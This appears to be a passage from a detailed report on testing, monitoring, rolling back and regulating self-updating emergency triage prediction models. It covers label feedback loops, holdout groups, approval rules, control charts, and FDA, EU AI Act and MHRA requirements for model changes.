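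When a department withdraws a model version, nurses can assign triage levels themselves, using the ESI or another scale. But patients already in the waiting room still have levels from that version. At three to five minutes each, reassessing 30 of them would take one nurse 1.5 to 2.5 hours. The department would have to start with the groups whose urgency the model most likely underestimated, or call in more staff.

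Withdrawing a triage tool would also shift the workload. Suppose a department with 200 visits a day used a tool that changed its triage levels as much as TriageGO did at Yale. If the department went back to its earlier pattern after withdrawing the tool, the number of patients at levels 4 and 5 would fall from about 71 a day to 48. The other 23 would join the more urgent queues, probably without extra staff to see them.

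A department can prepare by working some planned shifts without the software. These shifts would give nurses practice and show managers how many staff they would need. They would also produce outcome records that the current model had not influenced, which later versions could learn from more safely.

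## Testing, monitoring and reversing updates

A charge nurse can switch off a bad version only after someone has noticed that it is bad, and in triage that can take weeks. A hospital can catch more faults before they reach patients if it treats each update as a separate release:

1. Engineers freeze a candidate version, so that its weights, cut-offs and data processing stop changing.
2. They test it on records that no version has trained on, overall and in chosen groups of patients.
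3. They run it on arriving patients without showing staff the results, a practice known as *shadow mode* or a silent trial.
4. The department uses it for a small share of patients.
5. Staff monitor it as its use widens.
6. If it does worse than expected, the department goes back to the previous version.

No study cited here follows a triage model through all six steps. The tests also rely on recorded outcomes, so a bad version could pass every test if the labels are misleading.

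### Freezing a candidate and testing it on past patients

Test results apply only to the version tested, so if a model updates every night, Monday's results don't cover the version in use on Tuesday. A hospital could instead let a copy of the model keep learning in the background and freeze a snapshot every month or two to test as the next candidate for release.

The protected test records lose their value if engineers use them too often. Suppose they try 20 candidates on the same 300 critical patients, and every candidate has a true *sensitivity* (the share of patients with the outcome that the model flags) of 80%. If the candidates make independent errors, the best one will appear to have a sensitivity of about 84% by chance. Testing each candidate only on patients who arrived after the freeze avoids this but takes longer.

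Past records also share the faults of the training data, such as patients who walked out being coded as safe discharges, so a candidate model that has learned these faults will still score well in the test. A few hundred records hand-labelled by clinicians would help expose the faults, at least in larger patient groups.

### Shadow mode

Shadow mode tests whether the software works on live data. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran twelve models silently at Stanford Health Care for five weeks. When a clinician ordered a blood test, a model predicted whether the result would be abnormal. All twelve models had an AUROC 0.01 to 0.08 lower on live patients than on past records, though chance could explain the smallest gaps. The sodium model's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Corbin and colleagues suggest that performance dropped because patients had changed, some data in the research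 database were not available in time for a live prediction, and the research and live databases did not match perfectly. They recommend basing the decision to release a model on its results in shadow mode.

Shadow mode cannot reveal a feedback loop, because clinicians do not see the model's scores and so the scores cannot affect care. Adam and colleagues make this point about error amplification in their 2022 paper.

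Silent trials of updates have a further problem, because the old version is still in use and affects the outcomes. For example, the earlier group of similar patients has a 0.4 risk of serious harm if they wait and 0.1 with priority care. The department gives priority at scores of 0.2 or more, and the current version gives these patients 0.4, so they get priority care. Two candidate updates run in the silent trial.

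| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for this group | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Harm recorded during the trial | 10% | 10% |
| Apparent calibration | Far too high | Perfect |
| Harm after release | 10% | 40% |

The trial favours candidate B, which would send these patients back to the queue.

Simulation can partly fill the gap. Adam and colleagues propose setting aside some of the test data to simulate a series of future updates in which wrong predictions can become labels. Developers then choose the model or cut-off that performs best on average across the series, even if another does better at the start. The best choice depends on how often wrong predictions become labels, which nobody has measured in triage, so developers would have to try several assumed rates.

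### Holdout groups

A more direct solution is to collect outcomes that the model has not influenced. Liley and colleagues propose a *holdout group*, a random set of patients for whom the software calculates no score. Staff treat these patients without the tool, and developers train the next version on their outcomes. Comparing the holdout group with other patients would also serve as a continuing clinical trial of the tool.

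A holdout group removes the model's influence on the labels but not the nurses'. A nurse would still send the man with the swollen throat straight in, and his record would still look harmless. The group would also contain few critical patients. In a department with 200 visits a day, a 5% holdout would include 3,650 patients a year, of whom about 73 would be critical if the rate were 2%. That is enough to estimate the overall risk to within about a quarter, but not to train a complicated model.

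The ethical objection is that holdout patients lose whatever benefit the score brings. Suppose nurses alone recognise 66% of critical patients, as in the Kaiser study, and nurses with the tool recognise 80%. About ten more critical patients a year would then get too low a priority because they were randomly assigned to the holdout group. Many would be too ill to give meaningful consent, and the holdout would mostly benefit later patients. Liley and colleagues say the ethics need careful consideration but do not settle the question.

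There are good reasons to withhold the score from a holdout group of patients, at least when the tool is new. The hospital may not know whether the score helps, and each large update makes its effect uncertain again. Holdout patients still get a nurse's assessment, as patients did before emergency departments had such tools. If nobody collects outcomes unaffected by the score, a model that gradually learns to underestimate risk could harm many more people than the holdout does.

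These replies weaken as evidence grows that the tool prevents harm. A hospital could then shrink the group, or calculate every score and show only the very high ones. Showing those scores would protect the patients at greatest risk, but the hospital would have no labels for them that the tool had not influenced.

In their 2020 paper, Adam and colleagues warn that randomised decisions may make clinicians stop trusting a model, because it would treat two similar patients differently. Hiding some scores at random is less confusing than changing them. Staff would still need to know that a blank score is unrelated to the patient's condition, since clinicians in the experiment on withheld predictions may have found a blank reassuring.

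Corbin and colleagues built software that can randomly hide predictions from clinicians, though they report using it only for silent trials. If some predictions were hidden, analysts would have to weight the results, as with the sampled label reviews, to estimate how the model would perform if it did not influence care.

### Varying care, or modelling it

Liley and colleagues also suggest controlling how staff respond to a score. The hospital would keep the score fixed and specify the response to each value, for example oxygen and a bed within ten minutes. Because analysts would know what each patient received, they could estimate how risk depends on the patient's condition after treatment, then adjust the response to prevent more harm. This works if staff follow the rules and the database records everything they change. Liley and colleagues leave the general case, in which some changes go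 unrecorded, as an open problem.

The department could measure urgency directly by randomly assigning patients to level 2 or level 3 and comparing their outcomes. It could include only patients whom clinicians thought either level would suit. If waiting raised the rate of harm from 10% to 14%, the department would need about 1,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. For tools that show a warning only above a cut-off, Corbin and colleagues mention comparing patients just above it with those just below. This doesn't require anyone to withhold warnings, but the result applies only to patients near the cut-off.

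With causal modelling, analysts try to get the same answer from ordinary records. They estimate what would have happened if a treated patient had waited, using similar patients who did wait, perhaps because the department was full. They need records of each patient's treatment, its timing, and measurements from several points in the visit. If nurses hurried some patients through for unrecorded reasons, those patients will seem comparable to healthier ones who waited, and the estimate will be wrong.

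### Discarding suspect labels

The simplest option is to leave out labels that the model may have altered. In their 2020 intensive care simulations, Adam and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with an ideal method that removed every false label. Removing all patients whom the model had flagged came closest to the ideal. Removing surplus positive labels at random, until their share matched the original data, did almost as well. Removing only the flagged patients with the lowest scores did worst. The ranking was the same when the model started with a false positive rate of 5% instead of 20%. However, removing flagged patients also raised AUROC when there was no feedback loop, so part of its success may be specific to these data.

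The two better methods both have weaknesses in triage. In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 patients needed critical care. The model also flagged 97 patients who did not need it, and ten of those were admitted to critical care as a precaution. Suppose the model correctly flagged 24 of the 30.

| | Patients left | True positive labels | False positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 30 | 10 |
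| Remove ten positive labels at random | 990 | 22.5 on average | 7.5 on average |
| Remove everyone flagged | 879 | 6 | 0 |

Random removal restores the overall rate, but a quarter of the positive labels are still wrong. Removing every flagged patient eliminates the false labels but also most of the true ones, so the apparent risk falls from 3% to 0.7%. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, the original training data still supplied correctly labelled positive cases, which a model that had dropped its old records would lack.

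Finding the individual false labels is much harder, because labels that agree with the model rarely look suspicious. The 2022 paper tested three methods on income and credit data. On the income data, the methods found random errors fairly well but did worse on errors that came from the model's own predictions. On the credit data, none beat chance at finding the model's errors.

For intensive care, removing the records of all flagged patients was again the best method in 2022. Adam and colleagues still recommend Hausman rescaling, a simple correction that keeps all the records and adjusts for the known false positive rate. If 10% of patients without the outcome get a false label, a group with a true risk of 0.20 will have positive labels 28% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20). During training, the correction compares 0.28 with the labels but keeps the group's risk score at 0.20. It assumes that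 every patient without the outcome is equally likely to get a false label, whereas a triage tool would create false labels mainly among the patients it flags.

### Small losses that add up

Approving each candidate unless it is meaningfully worse than the current version can let small losses add up. If the allowed loss is 0.01 in AUROC, a model can pass twelve monthly reviews and still fall from 0.87 to 0.75 in a year.

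Feng, Emerson and Simon study this problem, which drug researchers call *bio-creep*, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They assume that a manufacturer may propose any change, including a harmful one, and that an automatic rule decides whether to approve it. The rule approves a change if neither the model's sensitivity nor its specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag) falls by more than 0.05, and at least one of them rises.

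In one simulation, each candidate version lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated with each update. Every candidate was therefore acceptable compared with the one before, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 0.0125, so both would be 0.075 lower after twelve updates. A rule that compared each candidate only with the latest version allowed this deterioration, while rules that compared each candidate with every version approved so far kept the deterioration under control.

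Comparing candidates only with the original version doesn't work well either. In another simulation, candidates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Versions that had lost most of the earlier gains could still pass because they were better than the original. Comparing candidates only with the latest version gave the best average performance in this simulation, because that rule approved good updates more readily than the stricter rules.

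Repeated testing also gives bad candidates more chances to pass. If twelve bad candidates each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. One of the stricter rules limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, and the simulations set this limit at 0.2 over 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. The other stricter rule restores some of the allowance whenever a version proves better than the last benchmark, which suits a developer who can tolerate occasional setbacks.

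Feng and colleagues designed these rules for a stable population and based them on a model's accuracy rather than on what happens to patients. They note that even defining a bad approval is difficult if the ranking of versions keeps changing. An emergency department's population changes, so the limits on bad approvals might not hold there. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses how to approve good updates while the population changes.

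### Recalibration with a guarantee

Another approach limits how far an update can go. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, leave the original model in place and learn a correction to its score s:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ₀ − θ₁s))

The method starts with a range of plausible values for the correction's parameters, θ₀ and θ₁, centred on the original model's calibration. After each labelled patient, it uses Bayes' rule to narrow or shift the range, then predicts with the average over the range. A narrow starting range makes the correction change slowly. The correction can also include a few patient features, or a second model that retrains continually.

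The guarantee is that, over a long run of patients, the updated model's average loss (the measure of error that training uses) will be at most slightly worse than the locked model's. With d correction parameters and T patients, the limit on the extra loss is proportional to (d/T) × ln(1 + T/d). For two parameters, this expression is 0.022 after 500 patients and 0.003 after 5,000. The guarantee holds however the patients change. A variant designed for corrections that shift over time can adapt faster, but part of its limit does not shrink as patients accumulate.

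Feng and colleagues tested both methods on the task of predicting a diagnosis of chronic lung disease, using data from 108,002 admissions to a San Francisco hospital system between 2012 and 2020. A calibration error of zero is perfect.

| | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Locked model | 0.904 | 1.526 |
| Basic method, correcting the score only | 0.906 | 0.693 |
| Variant, correcting the score only | 0.907 | 0.450 |
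| Continual retraining alone | 0.924 | 0.657 |
| Basic method, combining locked and retrained models | 0.924 | 0.429 |

The combination ranked patients as well as continual retraining did and was better calibrated. But the guarantee covers only average performance, so predictions can still be poor for a time. When Feng and colleagues made the retrained model suddenly worse in a simulation, the combined predictions also got worse before recovering. The guarantee also does not cover each group of patients separately. In another simulation, correcting the score without regard to group left a calibration error of 0.590 in a group that made up 20% of patients and 0.176 in everyone else. Both errors were much lower than with the locked model, but a guarantee for the smaller group would require a separate correction trained on that group alone.

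The guarantee's most serious limit for triage is that it compares predictions with recorded outcomes. If priority care prevented harm in a group and a correction lowered the group's score as a result, the correction would satisfy the guarantee even if the group then lost its priority. Feng and colleagues require outcomes that allow an unbiased evaluation, and warn that this requirement can fail badly where predictions are meant to change urgent care. They suggest waiting until missed diagnoses emerge, withholding predictions for a random set of patients, or estimating what would have happened without the prediction. They consider the last two difficult and in need of more research.

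### How long a fault takes to show

Suppose a release lowers the model's sensitivity for critical illness from 80% to 70%. The department has 200 visits a day and 2% of patients are critical, so it sees four critical patients a day. Analysts want a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of critical patients they need is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109

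At four a day, that takes about 27 days, during which the model misses about 11 critical patients whom the previous version would have flagged. If analysts also have to wait 30 days for each label, the result arrives after 57 days, by which time the model has missed about 23 such patients.

A model that updates every week will have changed three more times by day 27. The 109 patients are spread over four versions, so the test measures their average performance. If analysts tested each version on its own 28 critical patients, they would detect the fall only about a third of the time. Weekly updates therefore arrive faster than anyone can check them. Updating so often may also bring little benefit, since monthly retraining at the Perth children's hospital was almost as accurate as weekly retraining.

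Smaller groups take much longer. The table shows roughly how many days the same test would need, before any label delay.

| Critical patients in the group | Sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% | To 60% | To 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a day (whole department) | 27 days | 7 days | 3 days |
| 1 a day | 109 days | 29 days | 13 days |
| 1 every five days | 545 days | 145 days | 65 days |

Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. With ten separate groups, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will signal a fall when nothing has changed. Analysts can reduce this by allowing each test only a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, but each would then need about 200 critical patients instead of 109. For a group with one critical patient every five days, it would be better for a clinician to read the notes of every critical patient the model missed, which at a sensitivity of 70% is about one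 every 17 days.

### Releasing to a few patients first

A limited release protects patients from obvious failures, such as a version that puts everyone with chest pain at level 4, but it protects them less from subtle ones. If the department uses the new version for 10% of patients, that version will take 272 days to triage 109 critical patients, and by then it will have missed about 11 more of them than the old version would have.

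Running both versions at once also lets the department compare patients scored by each over the same weeks, so a flu season would affect both groups. This comparison requires more patients because the sensitivity of both versions must now be estimated. With equal groups, the test needs about 231 critical patients in each, which would take 115 days. The two groups also share one queue, so moving a patient up in one group can delay someone in the other.

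### Control charts

Analysts can monitor a model continuously, instead of waiting for one test, by using a control chart, which plots a measure over time and marks how far chance alone should move it. With 120 critical patients a month and a sensitivity of 80%, a common lower limit, three standard deviations below the expected value, is 69%. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the monthly figure would drop below that limit only about two months in five, so the fall would typically take two or three months to detect.

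A cumulative sum chart is better at finding a small, lasting change. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, it adds 0.41 (ln(0.3/0.2)) to a running total for every critical patient the model misses and subtracts 0.13 (ln(0.8/0.7)) for every one it flags. The total never goes below zero. It tends to drop back while sensitivity stays at 80% and to climb once sensitivity falls to 70%. By a standard approximation, an alarm set at 3 would detect the fall in about three weeks on average, plus the label delay, and would give about two false alarms a year.

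Both charts can mislead if using the model changes patients' outcomes. Suppose 100 patients would need critical care without the tool, and the model flags 80 of them. Prompt treatment keeps half of those 80 out of critical care. The records then list 60 critical-care patients, 40 of them flagged, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 67%. If the department had set the chart's expected sensitivity at 80% based on a silent trial, the chart would soon signal a fault even though the tool was helping patients avoid critical care.

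False alarms that become labels have the opposite effect. In the example with ten precautionary admissions, sensitivity appears to rise from 24/30 (80%) to 34/40 (85%), although the model has not improved. Adam and colleagues used this effect to test for feedback loops in their 2020 paper. If the share of positive cases that the model flagged is significantly higher after release than before, the model may be creating its own labels. In their simulations with 1,000 training records, the test needed 440 new patients to detect a loop when the model's false positive rate was 5%, and 20 when it was 20%. With 100 training records, the loop developed so quickly that the false positive rate had risen from 5% to 25% by the time the test detected it.

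### Stopping and reversing

An automatic stopping rule specifies in advance which results trigger which actions. Some actions are more disruptive than others, so they need different triggers. Pausing updates for a few weeks does little harm, so software could do it after a weak signal. Hiding the scores removes any help they give and changes the workload, so it needs stronger evidence or a charge nurse's judgement. As the 67% example shows, a rule that withdrew the tool whenever its sensitivity appeared to fall might withdraw it because it was working well.

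Some useful signals, such as the share of patients assigned to each triage level, need no outcome labels and are available within days. If 25% of patients normally get level 1 or 2, chance should rarely move that share by more than about 9 percentage points in a day, or 3.5 in a week. A larger shift straight after an update suggests that the update caused it, but a person still has to find out whether the new levels are better or worse.

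Restoring the previous version corrects only the scores. The outcomes recorded under the faulty version are still in the database, and the model may learn the same fault again from them if nightly updates resume. Engineers have to pause learning, identify which version scored each patient, and decide which records to leave out of training.

By the time a hospital needs to go back to the previous version of a model, that version may not recognise newer complaint codes, and its calibration may no longer suit current patients. The hospital can check for both problems by keeping the previous version running in shadow mode for as long as it might be needed.

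## What regulators allow and require when a medical model changes

Medical device law partly determines whether a manufacturer may release an update and what testing it must do first. Regulators have traditionally authorised one version of a device and required a new application before any significant change. That works for a locked model, but a continuously learning model could need a new application each time learning changed it significantly. The United States and the European Union now let manufacturers describe some future changes in advance, and the United Kingdom's regulator supports the same idea. None of the three expressly requires a clinician to check the outcome labels a model learns from.

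### When triage software is a medical device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to help diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which products qualify. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the full document, lists four criteria, all of which the software must meet to be exempt:

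1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

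A triage model that uses one set of vital signs could meet the first criterion, because the FDA does not generally treat routine measurements from a single encounter as a pattern. Software that rescores waiting patients using hourly pulse and oxygen readings would not meet the criterion.

The fourth criterion is the main obstacle for triage. The FDA considers that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Several of its examples describe similar software on either side of the line:

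| Not a focus of FDA enforcement | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease events | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Recommends one for back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

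The FDA also treats sepsis alerts as devices, along with software that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre. None of the FDA's examples describes a general emergency triage tool, but such a tool would almost certainly fail the fourth criterion. Some patients' problems, such as a sprained ankle, are not time-critical, but the software has to score every patient before anyone can tell who can safely wait.

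The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that the 2026 guidance removed most of the earlier language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion. This makes little difference to triage software, because failing any one criterion is enough to make software a device.

### Changes authorised in advance

The highest-risk devices need premarket approval to reach the US market. Many others need a 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. Lower-risk devices that have no predicate can go through De Novo classification.

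In December 2022, Congress added section 515C (21 U.S.C. § 360e-4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

The FDA can authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A manufacturer therefore cannot sell a weak triage model on the promise that it will improve with experience. The FDA may also require labelling that reflects the changes, performance standards for each change, and notification if the device stops working as intended.

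Section 515C also limits how changes spread from one product to the next. If permitted updates lower a triage model's sensitivity from 80% to 77%, a competitor that uses the model as its predicate must still compare its product with the 80% version. However, the FDA notes that the updated version can also become a predicate if the manufacturer later obtains a new clearance for it.

### What a plan contains

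The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts that a change control plan for an AI device should contain. The agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the summary of the 2025 edition lists the same three parts. The details here come from the 2024 text. The guidance is not legally binding, and it uses "should" to mean a recommendation.

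The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. The FDA advises manufacturers to propose only a few, each specific enough to test. The description should also cover how often the manufacturer expects to update the model and whether every hospital will get the same update. If the model will adapt to each hospital separately, the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify that.

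The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers where new data come from, how the manufacturer decides the true condition of each patient, and how it keeps test data away from training.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift.
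- Performance evaluation covers the tests, the statistical methods and the results a new version must achieve.
- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches users, what they learn about it and how the manufacturer monitors it.

The protocol should also state that if a new version fails a test because of the planned change itself, the manufacturer will record the failure and leave the change out.

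The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, which partly prevents small losses from adding up. Suppose a model starts with a sensitivity of 80%, updates raise it to 88%, and the plan allows a loss of 2 percentage points in either comparison. If the manufacturer tested only against the original, a single update could lower sensitivity from 88% to 78%. With both comparisons, the same fall would take at least five updates, and sensitivity still could not go below 78% except by statistical error. The model could still lose all its earlier gains, which comparing each new version with every previous one would prevent.

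### How the FDA treats outcome labels

The FDA calls the recorded truth about each patient the *reference standard*, and it asks manufacturers to justify their choice as the most suitable one available. It also asks how uncertain the standard is, whether software determines it automatically, and what happens when a result is missing. For a triage model, these questions would cover patients who walk out, die at home, or are admitted because they lack help at home.

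One question in the guidance is whether errors in an imperfect reference standard are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them. The guidance does not mention feedback loops, but the question applies to them. In a triage feedback loop, the errors are correlated because the model's needless warnings cause some of the false labels. A manufacturer that answered honestly would have to explain how it planned to break that link, for example with a holdout group or clinician-reviewed labels.

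The FDA does not require clinicians to review the labels. If clinicians determine the reference standard, the manufacturer should describe how many take part, their qualifications, what they see and how they settle disagreements. Quality system rules require the manufacturer to review and approve design changes, but the guidance does not say that the approver must be a clinician.

Some of the FDA's other questions apply directly to emergency triage. The agency asks whether the software will rerun earlier patients' data through the new version and whether anyone will tell users if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. It also asks how the version will appear beside each output, whether users can opt out of an update, and whether there will be criteria for going back to a previous version. A hospital could ask any supplier the same questions.

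### Automatic updates

The FDA defines continuous learning as changes that software makes to a model automatically. If a person has to review a change or decide whether to release it, the FDA classes the update as manual. Its guidance covers both kinds and accepts that updates under a plan could range from yearly to continuous.

The agency is more cautious about automatic updates than manual ones. It says it will consider plans that include automatic updates, taking into account the device's risks and the agency's experience with such plans, and it advises manufacturers to discuss these plans with reviewers before applying. It also suggests "boundaries or guardrails" on how far automatic updates can go. None of the six hypothetical devices in the guidance updates its own model. In every example of a permitted change, the manufacturer makes the change and tests it before release.

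A guardrail could limit how far any patient's score moves from the score the FDA-authorised version would give. In the earlier example, the group's risk is 0.4 if they wait and 0.1 with priority care, and the cut-off for priority is 0.2. If the model learns from outcomes under priority care, its score for the group falls towards 0.1. A guardrail of 0.05 would stop the fall at 0.35, which is above the cut-off, so the group would keep its priority.

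The same guardrail would also block useful learning. Suppose a new infection raises another group's risk from 0.10 to 0.30. The model could raise the group's score only to 0.15, so these patients would stay in the ordinary queue until the manufacturer released a reviewed update. The guardrail would still protect patients whose authorised scores were right, and misleading outcome labels could not weaken it because it does not use them.

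### Testing a model that updates after every patient

Neither section 515C nor the guidance forbids outright the sale of a triage model that adjusts its weights after each labelled visit without clinical review. But a manufacturer applying to sell one would find it difficult to write a plan that meets the FDA's recommendations.

A department with 200 visits a day would produce 73,000 updates a year. Testing a single tiny update would reveal almost nothing, so the manufacturer would have to test the accumulated effect of many. Based on the earlier figures, the department would need about 27 days to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, and the model would have changed about 5,400 times by then.

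The software could instead test every update on a fixed set of past patients, but the test would lose its value with repeated use. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data. It also says test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. A model that learns from only one hospital would therefore need a regular supply of test data from other sites, whose patients might not resemble that hospital's.

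Telling hospitals about the changes would be just as hard. The FDA recommends that labelling describe the current version's performance and the data behind each change, but no hospital could use 200 such descriptions a day. The manufacturer could instead describe the permitted range of behaviour, but a nurse would not know how the model was behaving within that range at a given time.

Finally, the manufacturer would have to justify using automatic outcome labels as the most suitable reference standard. This justification would probably be the weakest part of the application, because the labels miss patients whom fast treatment saved and patients who came to harm elsewhere.

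The manufacturer would have a much better chance if it released frozen candidates every month or two, as described earlier. These would be manual updates in the FDA's terms if a person decided on each release. The Perth results suggest that updating this way would sacrifice little accuracy.

### Changes that need a new application

A plan covers only the changes it specifies, and only if they are made in the way it specifies. The FDA's hypothetical examples concern other devices, but most have a close equivalent in triage. The last column applies the same reasoning to a triage model.

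| Change to a triage model | Closest FDA example | New application? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more visits, with the planned labels and tests | A patient monitor retrained to give fewer false alarms | No |
| Predicting who will deteriorate later, when the device was authorised to detect who is unstable now | A monitor that begins to predict instability before it starts | Yes |
| Training on a different outcome label from the one in the protocol | Ventilator software that used a different reference standard | Yes |
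| Adding photographs of the patient, which the plan did not mention | Skin software that adds a heat-sensitive camera | Yes |
| Using an adult model for children | An imaging system used on patients outside its intended population | Yes |
| Letting patients score themselves at home | Skin software offered directly to patients | Yes |

A manufacturer might not expect the third row to cover a change in how patient outcomes are coded. The Perth researchers, for example, tried several ways of coding patients who transferred to other hospitals. If the protocol fixed one coding and the manufacturer later switched to another, the FDA would probably consider that a different reference standard. The change might need a new application even if it improved the labels.

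If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA says the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded", meaning nobody may legally sell it, and the agency can seek seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer can always decide not to make a planned change, but changing the plan itself generally requires another application.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses in Annex III, point 5(d), alongside software that sets priorities for dispatching ambulances. Companies can argue that some systems on the list are not high-risk, but not if the system profiles people, which includes using personal data to predict someone's health.

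Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. This clearly covers the feedback loop in which a triage model's needless warnings lead to admissions that the model then learns from. The wording fits less well when a correct warning prevents harm and the good outcome makes the patient look low-risk in the data the model learns from. A manufacturer could argue that the original output was accurate, so there was no biased output to control. A regulator could reply that the next version's low score is biased and affects later patients. Article 10 also requires developers to examine training data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

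Article 43(4) is the closest European equivalent of a PCCP. A substantial modification normally requires a new *conformity assessment*, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. But if a system keeps learning, changes that its provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The provider must describe both the changes and how it will keep the system compliant. Limits on scores and a fixed set of release tests might meet that standard, but a statement that "the model will learn from new patients" is unlikely to.

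The AI Act lets providers carry out this assessment themselves for triage systems that are not medical devices. For medical devices, the Medical Device Regulation usually requires a *notified body*, an independent organisation that governments appoint to assess products. Under that regulation's Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Most triage models that qualify as devices would therefore need a notified body, which would check the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment.

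The Act's rules on human oversight mainly support case review. Under Article 14, people who supervise a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Hospitals must give this role to people with suitable training and authority. A charge nurse who could hide the scores during a night shift would fit the description. These rules do not require anyone to read the outcome labels or approve each planned update.

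Providers must also collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 days if someone has died. For medical devices, most such reports go through the device regulation's own reporting system. Either way, the duty depends on someone connecting the harm with the software. The manufacturer might never learn that its model had given a low priority to the man who walked out with chest pain.

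### Which European date applies

The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed most duties for high-risk AI. They begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The earlier date applies to a triage system that is not a device.

A triage system that is also a medical device belongs to both groups. The cautious reading is that the earlier date applies, because Annex III covers triage whether or not the software is a device. A manufacturer might argue that the later date applies because its assessment takes place under device law, but relying on that argument without advice from its notified body would be risky.

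Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This rule is hard to apply to a model that learns a little every night, because each update may be insignificant, yet after a year the model could rank patients quite differently.

### The United Kingdom and international principles

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has supported change plans since at least 2023, when it published guiding principles on them with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, a plan should stay within the device's original purpose, be based on evidence, match the level of risk and be clear to users. It should also include ways to detect a failing change and to stop or reverse it. The principles are firmer on this point than the FDA's own guidance, in which the agency only asks whether a manufacturer will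 have criteria for reversing a change.

The same three regulators published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. One is that developers should focus on how well clinicians and software perform together. For an update to a triage model, that would mean testing whether nurses still catch its errors, because a rise in AUROC cannot show this. Another is that developers should monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining. Neither set of principles is legally binding.

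The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator use real products to work through problems that existing device rules handle poorly. Companies could use such a programme to test a self-updating triage model under supervision before general sale. In 2025 the government set up a national commission to advise the MHRA on new rules for AI in healthcare. Until new rules take effect, general device law still applies to triage devices in Great Britain, and since June 2025 it has included stronger duties to monitor products in use.

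### The rules side by side

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | Possible under an authorised PCCP, and the FDA suggests limits on their range | Possible if the provider fixed and documented the changes in advance | The MHRA supports change plans; general device law applies |
| Clinical review | Manufacturer must approve design changes; no clinician required | Staff must be able to override and stop the system; no label review required | No specific rule for learning models |
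| Feedback loops | Not named, but the FDA asks about correlated errors | Article 15(4) requires developers to reduce them | Covered only by general duties to manage risk |
| Monitoring | Plan should describe monitoring in use | Required for as long as the system is in use, with deadlines for incident reports | Required, with incident reports |

### The dispute over locked models

In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (*Science*, 2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues called the regulator's choice the "update problem". A regulator can authorise only the version it has examined, which gives up the benefits of learning, or it can let the model keep learning, in which case patients may encounter software that nobody has evaluated. Responding to early FDA proposals that included the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), they argued that regulators should focus on continuously monitoring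 and controlling risks, and rely less on asking manufacturers to predict future changes.

The evidence on drift supports the first half of this argument. The model at Perth Children's Hospital became much less accurate although its weights had not changed. Approval of a locked model guarantees that the software stays the same, but the patients and the hospital still change. Drift also somewhat complicates section 515C's requirement that a device be safe without its planned changes, because a manufacturer may be able to show this at approval but not three years later.

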